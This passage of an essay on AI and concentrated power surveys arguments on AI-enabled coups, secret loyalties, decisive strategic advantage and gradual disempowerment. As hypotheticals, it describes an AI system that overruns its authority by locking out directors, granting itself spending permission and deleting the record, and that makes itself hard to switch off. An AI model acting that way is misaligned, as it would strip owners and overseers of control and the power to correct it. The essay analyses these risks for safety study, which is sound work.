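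A government that can tax a fortune to redistribute it can also take it, which limits what owners could count on. If money could buy almost any kind of work, the things it still couldn't buy, including permits, treaties and the command of armies, would become more valuable. L Rudolf L does not deny this, and in a later discussion expected states to remain the most powerful institutions. In the essay, "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money.

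Owners might also lose control of what they own. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that people could live off an AI economy they owned, but that this would not happen by default, even if they began with all the capital. If AI systems ran everything and shareholders could not follow what the systems were doing, people would be like Means's child who owns a business, with a large interest and almost no power.

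### Command without human consent

Forethought's Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar emphasize institutions more in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that anyone who seizes a country has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader with AI systems to do these people's work would not need them. The report describes systems openly loyal to the head of an institution, systems built with secret loyalties, and cases in which a few people have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

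Stead and Hobbs make a similar argument in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They use Weber's definition of power and point out that heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. Company leaders rely on boards and senior executives in the same way. If AI systems did these people's work, a leader could carry out his will directly. Ordinary people would also lose the influence they have from being able to withhold their labour or military service.

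Hume thought that even a tyrant had to lead his guards by their opinion. Machine guards have no opinion of their ruler's right to rule, and they don't desert because other guards seem about to. Ceaușescu might have survived December 1989 with an army of such machines. An AI system in high office could also use such an army to rule without human consent. It could not do this with $1 million, or even $50 million, because no amount of money gives anyone lawful command of an army.

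This argument depends on the machines obeying the office-holder rather than the law. Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and no single official control them. Machines might be a better safeguard than soldiers because thousands of copies would refuse the same order at once, though a failure would also affect every copy. The die-roll experiments suggest that a warning in the instructions is not enough.

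Money and command are also less separate than they appear in the two arguments. The few companies that can afford the largest data centres decide who gets the most capable AI first. Even without a military post, a wealthy developer could build secret loyalties into systems it sold to an army.

### From many budgets to a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so great that whoever has it could overcome all opposition and take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). High leverage, meaning a high ratio of resources directed to resources owned, is weak evidence that AI systems could gain such an advantage through authority. If they directed a tenth of the world's spending and owned nothing, their leverage would have no finite value, but a clerk who sends out pensions also handles far more money than the clerk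 owns and has little power.

The capital equivalent is a better guide. Ten thousand copies in posts like the one in the example could use $22.5 billion over five years, or $4.5 billion a year. That is less than 1% of what the United States alone spends on defence, which is more than $800 billion a year. The copies would also have less discretion if they tried to spend the money on a war, since hardly any company buys weapons as part of its ordinary business.

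Some posts give far more power than their budgets suggest. Suppose an AI system decides who can log in to a company's computers and what each account can do. The post might direct only $500,000 a year, but the system could lock out the directors, give itself the division manager's permission to spend and delete the record of doing so. On the assumptions used for the $50 million post, the formula would value this post at only $112,500, because it counts only the money that a post directs. Similarly, an AI system that managed the security of the data centre it ran on could make itself hard to switch off.

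Even then, the system would have to keep its power after people objected, which neither the division manager nor Kerviel could do. A decisive advantage is by definition one that nobody can take back. Before its owners noticed, an AI system with borrowed authority would have to turn that authority into something they couldn't take back, such as machines that obeyed only the system and an electricity supply that nobody could cut off. Pizarro had a similar problem while he held Atahualpa captive.

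Whether an AI system could do this depends on its abilities and its surroundings, which the principal-agent account barely covers. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson responded to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that this literature gives no reason to expect disaster when agents are cleverer than the people they work for. They replied that economists have rarely modelled agents much more capable than their principals. Most models also assume that somebody will enforce the contract, and their results often change when the assumptions change slightly.

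Like this section's formula, the usual models measure what the agent can gain at the principal's expense while the relationship lasts. They don't cover an agent that could end the relationship on its own terms. We can use them to estimate how much an AI manager might skim from a budget, but not whether it could take over the company.

### Delegation one step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, describes how people could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. Companies that let AI make more of their decisions would do better than those that didn't, so the rest would have to follow. Governments and cultural institutions would face similar pressure. All these institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI took over those roles, people could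 still vote and own shares, but doing so would have less and less effect.

If, each year, a company handed an AI system a tenth of the decisions that people still made, people would make 35 per cent of the original decisions after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. No year would look very different from the one before, and the directors could truthfully say that they had the right to reverse any of the transfers.

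Critics can answer that governments have often slowed down profitable changes that voters disliked, and that owners have a strong interest in keeping that right usable. A company might, for example, require people to run each department without AI for one week a year so that they remember how. But its competitors could save money by not doing this.

On this account, no single AI system needs to have much power of its own. Suppose AI systems in 500 posts share control of a company's $50 million budget, and each directs almost none of the money to its own ends. The company could replace any one of them in an afternoon, but if none of its staff could still do the work, the replacement would have to be another AI system.
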